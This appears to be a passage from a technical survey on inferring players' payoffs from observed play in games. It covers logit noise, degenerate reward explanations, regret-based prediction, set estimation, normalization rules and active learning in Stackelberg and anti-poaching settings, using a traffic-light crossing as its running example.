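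The fourth condition holds if the noise is exchangeable, so that swapping the labels of the actions leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability can fail when some actions resemble each other. Suppose an indifferent driver chooses between the highway and two nearly identical back roads, and whatever makes one back road attractive on a given day makes the other attractive too. The driver might take the highway half the time and each back road a quarter of the time. An observer who assumes logit choice would infer that the highway is worth τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ more than either back road. Because the driver is indifferent, zero payoffs are correct here, and the devices that exclude them would exclude the correct explanation. More generally, whether play is uniform depends on how the observer divides behaviour into actions.

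Another approach is to compare several games and assume the noise has the same distribution in all of them, which Haile and colleagues call invariance. Under this assumption, indifferent drivers would go just as often whatever the others did, so drivers who go less often when traffic on the other road increases can't be indifferent. Invariance also implies that removing one of a player's options can't make any of the remaining ones less likely, provided the expected payoffs of those options stay the same.

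Invariance is a strong assumption, because people may well make larger errors when more is at stake. Haile and colleagues mention one experimental study that tested for a fixed noise distribution and rejected it, and others in which the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience. If noise and payoffs can both change from game to game, the observer gains nothing by comparing games.

Experiments support the general idea of noisy choice better than the logit formula. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests quantal response equilibrium on data from a series of matching pennies games, without assuming a particular noise distribution. The test rejects the equilibrium for the pooled data but can't reject noisy response for more than half of the individual subjects. People evidently differ, so a single model for all of them can fail even if each person fits the theory.

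In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) estimate both the noise in players' choices and each player's utility for money. They prove that play across a series of games determines both, provided that neither changes between games and the monetary rewards vary enough. In their matching pennies experiment, they strongly reject the logit formula. With flexible noise and utility, they can't reject quantal response for 70% of participants, whereas the conventional assumptions fail for about 70%.

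The noise that Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate has more small errors and more very large ones than logit noise, and fewer of moderate size. Its average isn't zero, because participants tended to choose the action at the top of the screen by mistake. An observer who assumed logit choice and didn't know the payoffs would have mistaken this habit for a preference. The positive result doesn't carry over to such an observer, because Hoelzemann and colleagues know how much money each outcome pays and assume that everybody prefers more money, so they exclude indifference before looking at any play.

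### Whether simplicity can replace assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out noise with a different shape for every action, even though such noise looks contrived. They consider a single person whose behaviour the observer knows completely. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions. Choosing the best action is one planner, and choosing it most of the time is another. If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

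They then describe three degenerate pairs that fit any behaviour. For a driver who obeys a traffic light, these would be:

- a driver who wants nothing and follows the rule "go on green, stop on red";
- a driver who wants only to follow that rule, and does so;
- a driver who wants only to break that rule, and always does the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The degenerate pairs need only that program and a few extra instructions, so in any reasonable programming language they are among the simplest pairs that fit. By a similar argument, reversing both the planner and the reward barely changes the length, so we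 can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

They also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, but this argument is weaker. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of every human bias, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple formula despite long efforts. These points suggest that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If behaviour results from goals and imperfect reasoning, the shortest program that generates it might compute it from them, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The counterargument is that a reasonable pair also has to specify how far each action falls short of the best one, which takes information that the behaviour alone may not supply.

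Even if the objection is right, the reasonable pair would be only a few instructions shorter, and a different programming language could reverse the order. That is a weak basis for deciding what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't provide them.

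Logit equilibrium already makes such an assumption by requiring τ to be positive. Reversing the signs of p, q and τ leaves the logit equation unchanged, so p = −2, q = −1 with τ = −0.49 fits the drivers' frequencies as well as Aumann's payoffs do. With these values, the drivers want to crash and usually choose the action they like less.

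## Working with every payoff function that fits

Most of the methods described so far try to single out one payoff function, so they need a rule that excludes the trivial ones. An observer can also avoid choosing one. To predict play, the observer can look for a prediction that makes sense whatever the players want, and to learn about the payoffs, the observer can report the whole set of payoff functions that fit and leave the choice to its users.

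### No more regret than the observed play

Waugh and colleagues developed the first approach for payoffs that are weighted sums of known features. Let f be a replacement, such as "stop whenever told to go", and let r_f(σ) list how much each feature would change on average for the player who made it. The regret of joint play σ under weights w is the most that any player could gain from a replacement:

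R(σ, w) = max over f of r_f(σ) · w.

Keeping every action as it is also counts as a replacement, so regret is never negative. If σ is the observed play, the predicted play σ̂ must satisfy

R(σ̂, w) ≤ R(σ, w) for every w.

The condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 at zero weights and at any weights that produce opponent-only payoffs. Trivial payoffs therefore can't make a bad prediction acceptable, because the prediction must also satisfy the condition at all other weights. Fu and colleagues describe the condition as a way to eliminate spurious solutions. The weights also need no scale rule, because doubling w doubles both sides. In an extended version from 2013, Waugh and colleagues let the observer restrict the weights to a known set, such as the non-negative weights, and their theorem assumes that this set contains zero.

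The requirement covers every set of weights because any of them could be the true one. If the players are within ε of equilibrium under their true weights, the prediction is too. Waugh and colleagues assume only that players prefer joint play with less regret, not that they are close to equilibrium, so a solution exists even when there are mistakes in the data.

There are infinitely many weight vectors to check, but a geometric argument reduces them to a few equations. Treat the list r_g(σ) for each replacement g as a point, and consider the solid shape that has these points as its corners. If the predicted list r_f(σ̂) lies outside the shape, some direction w separates it from all the observed points, and under those weights the prediction has too much regret. If it lies inside, it is a weighted average of the corners, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The condition is therefore equivalent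 to

r_f(σ̂) = Σ η_fg · r_g(σ), summed over g,

for every replacement f, where the numbers η_fg are non-negative and add up to one for each f. These equations are linear in the unknowns σ̂ and η. The observed play always satisfies them, so a solution exists.

### Features decide how much the prediction generalizes

If the payoff tables are unrestricted, the observed play is also the only solution. If a player gets −1 in one outcome and 0 in all others, the player could avoid the −1 by switching actions whenever that outcome was due, so regret equals the probability of that outcome. The prediction therefore can't assign any outcome more probability than the data do. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, they must be identical. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for games with many steps.

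At the crossing, two free numbers p and q are enough for this. The prediction matches the record, with no crashes, exactly one driver going 80% of the time and both stopping 20% of the time. Suppose instead the observer knows that avoiding a crash is worth twice as much as not waiting, so p = 2w and q = w, with only w unknown. Many predictions then satisfy the condition, and the observer needs another rule to choose among them.

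Waugh and colleagues choose the prediction with the highest entropy, the one that spreads probability most evenly. They measure a prediction by its log loss, the average negative log of the probability it gave to what happened. The maximum-entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case log loss over every true play that the regret condition allows.

| Outcome at the crossing | Observed, and predicted with p and q free | Predicted with p = 2w, q = w |
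|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0% | 15% |
| Exactly one goes | 80% | 59% |
| Both stop | 20% | 26% |

The prediction in the last column is an equilibrium for drivers with Aumann's payoffs, but it predicts crashes in 15% of meetings, although the data contain none. With one feature, the prediction keeps too little of the observed play, and with two, there is nothing left to generalize. The observer has to use enough features to avoid the first problem without causing the second, and this choice is an assumption about what the players care about. Trivial payoffs do no harm here, but the features matter as much as before.

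### Reading weights off the prediction

The maximum-entropy problem has a dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are weights instead of probabilities. Every replacement f gets its own weight vector θ_f, and the predicted probability of an outcome a is proportional to

exp(−Σ θ_f · r_f(a)), summed over f,

where r_f(a) lists the feature changes that f would cause in that outcome. Outcomes that players would regret are therefore unlikely. In the last column above, the only replacement that needs a non-zero weight is stopping instead of going, with a weight of 0.139 for each driver. In a crash both drivers would gain 2 by having stopped, so its probability is exp(−0.139 · 4) = 0.57 times that of both stopping.

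Waugh and colleagues suggest averaging these vectors to get a single estimate of what the players want. They use a version of the problem that permits small violations of the condition at a penalty of C per unit. In the dual, the sizes of the weight vectors, each measured by the sum of its absolute entries, can total at most C. Each vector's share of the average is its size divided by C, and the zero vector gets any remaining share.

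The trivial payoffs reappear at this step. With C = 1, the two drivers' vectors together get a 28% share and zero gets the other 72%, so the average is 2 · 0.139² ≈ 0.038. With C = 10, zero gets 97% and the average is 0.0038. The predicted play is the same in both cases, but the size of the estimated weights depends on a penalty the observer sets, and a very high limit on their size produces estimates close to indifference. Weights for different replacements can also have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

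Waugh and colleagues recommend setting C to at least the size of the true weights, because a lower limit would exclude them. An observer who doesn't know that size can first solve the problem without allowing violations and use the size of the resulting estimate. If C is too low, the prediction moves towards uniform play, which is what zero weights would produce.

### The routing game

The seven drivers with four routes come from the 2011 experiment by Waugh and colleagues. The features were travel time, distance, fuel and time spent standing still. The simulated drivers cared mainly about time and slightly about fuel, and they played an approximate correlated equilibrium with high total welfare. The researchers trained their method on samples of this play and compared it with three others: counting how often each of the 16,384 route combinations occurred, a logistic regression on the features,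 and a single-agent method trained separately for each driver.

With 16 observations, the regret method was already close to its best accuracy, and it beat all the others when data were scarce. Counting overtook it only after about 10,000 observations. Few observations can be enough because the method uses the data only to estimate average feature changes. A theorem shows that the number of observations that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of replacements times the number of features. In the routing game, which has 84 replacements and four features, about 1,900 observations guarantee with 95% probability that every estimated average is off by at most a tenth of the largest possible change, though the method needed far fewer in the experiment.

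The method could also predict play in games it had not seen. For this, Waugh and colleagues assume that weights with low regret in the old game have low regret in the new one as well. They permit violations because no play in the new game may satisfy the condition exactly. They tested four changes, with these log losses:

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Regret method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
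| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Lower is better, and the true play has a loss of about 2.7. The regret method therefore closed between 43% and 73% of the distance between the logistic regression and the truth. (Waugh and colleagues put the loss of a uniform guess at about 6.8, but with 16,384 equally likely combinations it would be 9.7 in natural logarithms or 14 in base 2. The differences between the methods are easier to trust than the levels.)

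In the extended version, Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the players doesn't hold in this experiment. It implies that players are indifferent between plays with equal regret, but the simulated play was chosen for its high total welfare. Without further constraints, the method can't learn such play exactly, however much data it has. They propose requiring the prediction to also match each player's average features, which fixes how well off the players are under any weights.

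They also tried the method on real behaviour, using a dataset of when six hotel chains opened or closed hotels in 40 Texas counties over 15 years. All the methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act in a given quarter. For quarters in which at least one did, the regret method improved on plain frequencies by 6.3%, the single-agent method by 4.1% and logistic regression by 1.8%. Choosing the features involved many decisions. The researchers kept 23 of 63 county features, gave each chain a share of them in proportion to the hotels it owned, and treated the chains as otherwise identical, which they say is incorrect.

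### Estimating the whole fitting set

Barbara and colleagues take the second approach. They consider two players with n actions each who play a Nash equilibrium. The observer sees only a sample of their actions and wants to find every pair of payoff tables that fits, with all payoffs between −1 and 1.

When the answer is a set of payoff tables, measuring its error requires a distance between sets. The distance between two tables is the largest difference between corresponding entries. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of tables is the largest distance from any table in either set to the nearest table in the other. It measures in both directions because an observer could otherwise get zero error by reporting every possible table.

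Even with this definition, a rarely played action can change the set abruptly. Suppose the other driver always stops and the driver always goes. The only requirement is q ≥ 0, so a payoff of 1 for going and −1 for stopping fits. Now suppose the driver stops once in a million meetings, which the theory treats as a choice. Since the driver uses both actions, they must be equally good, so q = 0. Making 1 and −1 equal changes at least one of them by at least 1, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is at least 1.

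After a thousand meetings, the observer has a 0.1% chance of having seen the driver stop, and so can't tell which of these very different sets is correct. Barbara and colleagues prove that this makes the general problem impossible to solve, because however many observations the observer collects, some action could be rare enough to stay hidden. Correlated equilibrium, which the paper leaves for future work, has the same kind of jump. An action's obedience gain must be non-negative if the action has any positive probability, but this condition places no restriction on payoffs when the probability is zero.

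One way out is to assume that players use each action either never or with at least some known probability π_min. To get within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ, the observer then needs a number of observations proportional to

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term covers the search for rare actions. For example, an action with probability 1% has a 5% chance of remaining unseen for about 300 rounds. The second term covers the accuracy of the estimated frequencies. It grows with n even though each table has n² entries, because the fitting set depends only on how often each player takes each action. A very simple procedure achieves this rate: estimate those frequencies and return all the payoffs that fit them. No other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

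But the assumption excludes occasional mistakes, which are common in real data. If a driver stops once by accident, the procedure rates going and stopping as equally good when the other driver stops.

The other solution is to accept approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than α by switching. If going is better than stopping by q, a driver who stops with probability π loses πq on average, so the condition allows any q up to α/π. With α = 0.2 and π = 0.05, this limit is 4. Payoffs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the occasional stops no longer rule out a strong preference for going. The set of payoff functions that fit doesn't jump, and the observer can estimate it without assuming a minimum probability.

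However, a small α requires many observations. For small ε, the number needed grows in proportion to (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α), so making α ten times smaller requires ten times as much data. The hardest cases are actions with a probability near α/2, where the limit α/π begins to matter. With α = 0.1, a driver who stops 5% of the time could have any q up to 2, but one who stops 6.5% of the time could have a q of at most 1.54. With α = 0.01, the same two limits apply to drivers who stop 0.5% and 0.65% of the time, and these drivers are much harder to tell apart.

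A large α causes a different problem, because it lets more payoffs explain every joint play. If no player's own action ever changes their payoff by more than α, no player can gain more than α by switching actions, so every joint play is an approximate equilibrium. With α = 0.2, this applies to all drivers whose p and q lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Under exact equilibrium, the payoffs that explain every joint play formed a thin slice of the fitting set, but a tolerance widens that slice into a solid region.

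### Games with many steps

When play has many steps, even a perfect record of equilibrium play leaves out situations that would arise only if somebody deviated. Tang and colleagues give the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers. If everyone follows the recommendations, the data never show what the app would recommend to a driver who left the route. A copy of the app could match the original in every recorded situation and still give advice elsewhere that makes leaving the route worthwhile. Tang and colleagues construct a game where, even with unlimited data, the copy's regret exceeds the original's by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

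They can avoid this if the data cover every situation often enough, or if the observer can ask the original what it would recommend. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on how much data an observer needs if it cannot ask. The bound depends on how well the data cover the situations that deviations could lead to.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterize the fitting set in such games and find that one observed equilibrium can fit rewards that make the game quite different. The equilibrium conditions compare a player's actions while the others keep to their observed play, so they don't constrain the player's rewards when the others do something else.

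In an earlier version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi explain this with a single-step game. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. The observer sees both hunt stag, and learns only that stag is at least as good as hare when the other hunter chooses stag. The payoffs in the last two columns below fit this observation as well as the true ones do.

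| Player's choice, other's choice | True payoff | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

In the true game, it is also an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare. The first alternative lacks that equilibrium because stag is always better. The second lacks it too, and has a new one in which one player hunts stag and the other hare. If the players followed this new equilibrium in the true game, the one hunting hare could gain 3 by switching to stag. Neither alternative is degenerate, so a ban on trivial payoffs would not have excluded them.

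Such errors add up over many steps. Freihaut and Ramponi measure them by the "Nash imitation gap", the most any player could gain under the true rewards by departing from the recovered play. They consider an observer who knows the equilibrium and the rules of the game exactly, picks any non-constant reward from the fitting set, and computes an equilibrium for it. They prove that in some games the gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, this is about 20 steps' worth of reward, the total at stake in the game.

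Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only the rewards that make every equilibrium of the true game an equilibrium. This would exclude both alternatives above, but zero rewards would still qualify. It also requires the observer to know all the equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general. They therefore turn to noisy choice, where players try every action and so reveal something about how they value each one. In their experiments with simple games, rewards recovered from noisy play created no new pure-strategy equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards.

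### When a decision needs one answer

Every exact fitting set includes zero payoffs, which limits what an observer can conclude from the whole set. For example, the engineer wants to know how often both drivers would go if the light failed. For drivers who aren't indifferent, the condition 0 ≤ q ≤ 2p means each goes with probability at most 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium, so both go in at most 44% of meetings. Once zero payoffs are included, the limit rises to 100%.

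A guarantee about welfare fares no better, since the light was harmful under one of the earlier payoff tables, which also fits the record.

Some questions have the same answer for every payoff function in the set. If the city fined drivers for disobeying the light, each obedience gain would rise or stay the same, so obedience would remain an equilibrium whichever of these payoff functions the drivers have. The earlier charge for going does not have the same effect across the set.

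Users with different purposes can start from the same set if they leave the choice of a single payoff function, such as the incenter, to a later step. But the engineer still has to exclude indifference to get from 100% to 44%, and to get lower she has to assume something about how much worse a crash is than a wait.

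## What different rules recover from the same data

To predict what happens when the light fails, the engineer needs one number, q/p, the value of not waiting relative to that of avoiding a crash. Every ratio from 0 to 2 fits the record. Several of the rules described earlier would give her a single ratio, but the resulting predictions differ widely.

### The rules at the crossing

One way to choose a ratio is to bisect the wedge of payoffs that fit. Its upper edge, q = 2p, rises at 63.4 degrees, so the bisector rises at 31.7 degrees and has the slope

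q/p = tan(½ arctan 2) = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

This is the incenter, which Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues recommend. It is also the circumcenter, because there are only two unknowns.

Another rule limits every payoff to the range from −1 to 1 and maximizes the smallest obedience gain. Since p and q are differences between two payoffs, neither can exceed 2. The gains are 0.4q on green and 0.4p − 0.2q on red. Raising p increases the gain on red at no cost, so p = 2. Raising q increases the gain on green but reduces the gain on red, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

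0.4q = 0.8 − 0.2q, which gives q = 4/3 and q/p ≈ 0.667.

An observer could instead maximize the sum of the gains, 0.4q + (0.4p − 0.2q) = 0.4p + 0.2q. This sum increases with both p and q, so both take their maximum value, 2, and the ratio is 1, which means the driver minds waiting at an empty crossing as much as crashing.

Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute payoffs. The smallest sum of absolute payoffs that produces p and q is p + q, so the observer maximizes

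(0.4 − λ)p + (0.2 − λ)q.

If λ is below 0.2, both coefficients are positive and the ratio is still 1. If λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, only p is worth its penalty, so p = 2 and q = 0. Above 0.4, neither is, so all payoffs are zero.

### When the light fails

In the symmetric equilibrium without the light, each driver goes with probability q/(p + q), so both go with the square of that probability.

| Rule | q/p | Each driver goes | Both go |
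|---|---|---|---|
| Bisect the wedge | 0.618 | 38.2% | 14.6% |
| Maximize the smallest gain | 0.667 | 40% | 16% |
| Maximize the sum of gains (λ below 0.2) | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| The same with λ between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| The same with λ above 0.4 | undefined | no prediction | no prediction |

All five rows fit the recorded play perfectly, so the engineer can't use the record to choose among them. The row with no crashes, which looks the safest, predicts that both drivers always stop and so never get across.

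The 40% in the second row equals how often each driver goes while the light works. To see why, suppose the light gives each driver green with probability g and otherwise shows both red. Equal gains then require gq = gp − (1 − 2g)q, which simplifies to q/(p + q) = g. The rule therefore predicts that drivers will go as often without the light as with it, however the city has programmed the light and whether the drivers are cautious or reckless.

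Small changes to the rules also change the recovered payoffs. The gains above are weighted by the probability of each light. If the observer instead uses the expected gain after a light has come up, the gains are q on green and (2/3)p − (1/3)q on red. Maximizing the smaller gain then gives q/p = 0.5 instead of 0.667. The sum of the gains becomes (2/3)(p + q), so p and q both drop to zero when λ passes 2/3, and no value of λ sets q to zero while leaving p positive.

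### What the rules assume about drivers

Bisecting the wedge stays away from both edges, so it implies that the drivers' motives are balanced. That would be reasonable for two motives of similar size, such as the dislike of two short delays, but hardly for the dislike of a crash and the dislike of a wait. The published arguments for bisection, such as the worst-case argument for the circumcenter in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021), are about limiting the damage from errors and provide no evidence about what drivers want.

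Maximizing the smallest gain assumes strong motives to obey under every light. An observer could believe this if somebody had designed the payoffs to secure obedience, for example with fines, or if drivers kept obeying despite frequent small temptations. Maximizing the sum assumes motives that are strong in total. The ratio of 1 results from giving every payoff the same limits. If the payoff from a crash could be as low as −100, with the others still between −1 and 1, p would be 101 and q would be 2, and both drivers would go in only 0.04% of meetings. The observer's knowledge of how severe crashes are matters far more here than the choice between maximizing the sum and maximizing the smallest gain.

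The penalty assumes sparse motives, meaning that only a few outcomes matter to a player. This is plausible when most outcomes are equivalent to the player, as they might be for somebody who only wants to avoid accidents. It is a poor assumption for drivers on their way to work, because it implies that they gain nothing by going on green.

Choi and Kim show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several methods for inferring a single decision-maker's rewards amount to choosing the most probable rewards under some prior, which makes the methods' assumptions explicit. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of the rewards, while a Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits one who expects them to be close to particular values. A penalty on absolute payoffs corresponds to a Laplacian prior centred on zero.

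Their simulations show why performance in the original setting is a poor test of the prior. On a 24 by 24 grid, they drew 36 reward weights from a Gaussian distribution and tried to recover them from the agent's movements. The error in the weights was 0.83 with the true prior and 4.45 with a uniform one. But plans based on the two sets of weights were about equally good on that grid, falling short of the best possible value by 0.16 with the true prior and 0.13 with the uniform one. With more weights to recover, the true prior also led to better plans.

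Averaging all the payoffs that fit still requires a belief about how likely each one is. If every payoff table with entries between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the tables that fit the crossing record have an average p of 0.85 and an average q of 0.54. The ratio q/p is then 0.64, and both drivers go in 15% of meetings. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that planning with the average reward minimizes the expected loss for a single decision-maker. The proof doesn't cover the failed light, because there the other driver's behaviour also depends on the unknown payoffs.

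They also prove that, in some problems, the uniform prior makes one behaviour more likely to be optimal than another before anyone has observed anything. They correct this by reshaping the set of possible rewards so that every deterministic behaviour is equally likely to be optimal. The average of the rewards that fit the data is then, up to scale and an added constant, 1 for the observed action in each observed situation and 0 for any other action.

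A driver described this way gets 1 for going on green or stopping on red, and 0 otherwise. This is the driver in Armstrong and Mindermann's example who wants only to follow the rule. In a situation missing from the data, such as a failed light, all actions get the same reward, so the method predicts no more there than zero payoffs do. Lazzati and Metelli found a similar effect in simulations. When they reversed the direction of every movement on a grid, the recovered behaviour still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions, although these now led the opposite way.

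### Changing the light's program

In the earlier case, the city reprograms the light to give each driver green 30% of the time and show both red 40% of the time. The same drivers still obey and their preferences haven't changed, but an observer who applies the rules to the new record gets different ratios.

| Rule | q/p from the first program | q/p from the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Bisect the wedge | 0.618 | 0.333 |
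| Maximize the smallest gain | 0.667 | 0.429 |
| Maximize the sum of gains, no penalty | 1 | 0 |

The last rule goes from recovering drivers who mind waiting as much as crashing to recovering drivers who don't mind waiting at all. Under the second program, the gains sum to 0.3p − 0.1q, so any positive q reduces the total.

The engineer can use the program to measure the ratio q/p instead. If each driver gets green with probability g and both get red with probability r, obeying a red light is worthwhile when gp ≥ rq, or q/p ≤ g/r. If she sets g = r = 1/3 and drivers still stop on red, q/p is at most 1. If they start running red lights, it is at least 1. She can then halve the remaining range with each further test by testing its midpoint.

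Drivers with Roth's payoffs have a ratio of 0.01 and would pass the tests at 1, 1/2, 1/4, down to 1/64. After these seven tests, the engineer would know that if the light fails, both drivers will go in at most one meeting out of about 4,200. She could not have learned this from the original record with any of the rules in the table. The last test would be tedious, though, because the light would have to show red to both drivers 97% of the time. The drivers would also need to know how the program had changed and keep the same preferences throughout.

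A normalization fixes a convention or chooses among payoffs that all make the recorded play an equilibrium, so we can't tell from the record whether the choice was right. Under a new program, drivers with some of those payoffs would obey and drivers with others wouldn't, so observing them under varied conditions provides evidence about their preferences that a normalization can't.

If equilibrium is exact, the assumption that drivers are indifferent is still consistent with every program, so the observer must also assume, as earlier, that choice is noisy and that the noise stays the same.

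Similar results hold for single decision-makers. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose how actions lead from one situation to the next. A logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the rewards as fully as theory allows, which is impossible in a single fixed environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that when choices are noisy, two sufficiently different environments typically determine the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a milder condition is enough if the aim is only to predict good behaviour in a new environment.

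### Watching one strategy forever

A player can change the conditions that another player faces by changing strategy. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and a follower responds. The follower chooses by the logit formula with a known temperature τ. The leader wants to learn enough about the follower's payoffs to choose a good strategy.

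Watching a follower's responses to one fixed leader strategy can be useless for recovering the follower's payoffs. Suppose the leader and the follower each choose north or south, and the leader goes north half the time. One possible follower gets 0.75 for choosing the same direction as the leader and 0.25 for choosing the other. Another has the reverse payoffs. Against this leader, both expect 0.5 from either direction, so both go north half the time. A follower whose payoff is always 0.5 does the same, so no number of observations against this leader would distinguish the three.

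The difference matters if the leader earns 1 whenever the follower goes north. With τ = 1, if the leader always goes north, the matcher goes north 62% of the time and the avoider 38%. If the leader always goes south, these percentages swap. A leader who guesses wrong about which follower it faces loses 0.24 compared with the best strategy, while one who keeps randomizing equally loses 0.12 against either follower.

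The general proof constructs such a pair of followers for any fixed strategy the leader might use. No method that sees only responses to that strategy can guarantee, with probability above 1/2, that the leader's loss is at most

⅓ · [1/(1 + exp(−1/τ)) − ½],

which is 0.077 for τ = 1. The proof uses followers who are exactly indifferent at the watched strategy, but the ambiguity is more common than that. If the follower went north 55% of the time, the leader would learn only that north is better by 0.2 on average. North could be better by 0.9 when the leader goes north and worse by 0.5 when the leader goes south, or the other way round.

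*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that different follower parameters lead to different responses whatever the leader does. The matcher and the avoider violate that assumption when the leader randomizes equally.

In this example, observing the follower's responses to a second leader strategy solves the problem. With unrestricted payoffs, a follower with m actions facing a leader with M actions has (m − 1)M payoff differences that matter, and the response to each leader strategy reveals m − 1 averages of them. Responses to M sufficiently different strategies therefore determine all the differences. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves such a result for a leader who can see the follower's exact probabilities.

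### Choosing informative strategies

Bergerault and colleagues describe the follower's payoffs with known features and unknown weights. Their non-degeneracy assumption requires that two permitted sets of weights produce different responses to at least one leader strategy. The follower's own action must therefore be able to change at least one feature. This excludes models in which all possible payoffs are opponent-only, because the leader could learn nothing from the follower. It doesn't exclude a follower with zero weights, because the leader could discover that follower's indifference from its uniform response to every strategy.

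Their method begins with a warm-up, in which the leader uses a planned mix of actions that covers every direction in which the weights could affect responses. After that, each round has three steps:

- estimate the weights that make the responses so far most likely;
- choose the strategy whose response should add the most information, given what earlier rounds have already revealed;
- play that strategy and record the follower's action.

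Information is measured by Fisher information, which is high when small changes in the weights would noticeably change the response probabilities. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to moving vehicles. The leader has a finite list of hypotheses about the follower and chooses movements that make the predicted responses differ as much as possible. In simulations, this identified the right hypothesis faster than random movements did. For the matcher and the avoider, this method would mean always going north or always going south.

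After K rounds, the loss from using the estimated weights is at most proportional to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed loss takes about four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method has a faster worst-case rate. If d is at least 32 and K is at least 4d, every method has an expected loss of at least (R/44)√(d/K) in some game with d features and leader payoffs of at most R in absolute value.

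The warm-up required for the upper guarantee grows exponentially with the strength of the follower's preferences relative to the noise, because followers who rarely make mistakes reveal less about their payoffs.

In a small test game, only one of the leader's actions affects the follower's incentives. If the leader takes it, the follower gives the response the leader wants 88% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.88. Every other action gives the leader 0.75. A leader who accepted the trivial estimate that the follower is indifferent would expect only 0.5 from the informative action, so would avoid it and never see the evidence against that estimate. The active method quickly found the informative action, while methods that chose strategies at random did much worse as the number of uninformative actions grew.

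### The anti-poaching test

For a more realistic test, Bergerault and colleagues simulated rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a model built from recorded elephant movements. The rangers lead by choosing how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and the poachers respond by choosing one of 23 locations. The poachers' features are the patrol's coverage of a location, the value of its animals, and the product of the two. Under the true weights, full coverage reduces a location's value to the poachers by two thirds.

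During training, the rangers' payoff was the negative of the poachers'. The researchers then used the recovered weights to plan patrols for ten other objectives that prioritized protecting locations differently. They compared the active method with five others. Two chose patrols at random, either once or in every round, and three observed poachers responding to a patrol strategy that was already in equilibrium.

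Over 50 simulation runs, the active method roughly matched or beat all the others. Its advantage was clearest on the new objectives. On the original objective, its results were much closer to those of the best method that watched an expert patrol, even though it had no expert to learn from. Using 50 warm-up rounds instead of none made little difference. The formula behind the guarantee would require around 100,000 warm-up rounds in this game, even ignoring its constants and logarithmic factors.

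The impossibility result probably played little part in this comparison. One fixed patrol strategy gives 22 equations for three weights, so with enough data it would usually identify them. The active method's advantage was that it provided more information from a limited number of observations. The simulated poachers also followed exactly the logit formula, features and temperature that the method assumed. Real poachers might care about something else, such as the distance to a road, and varying the patrols could then help rangers notice that the model's predictions were wrong.
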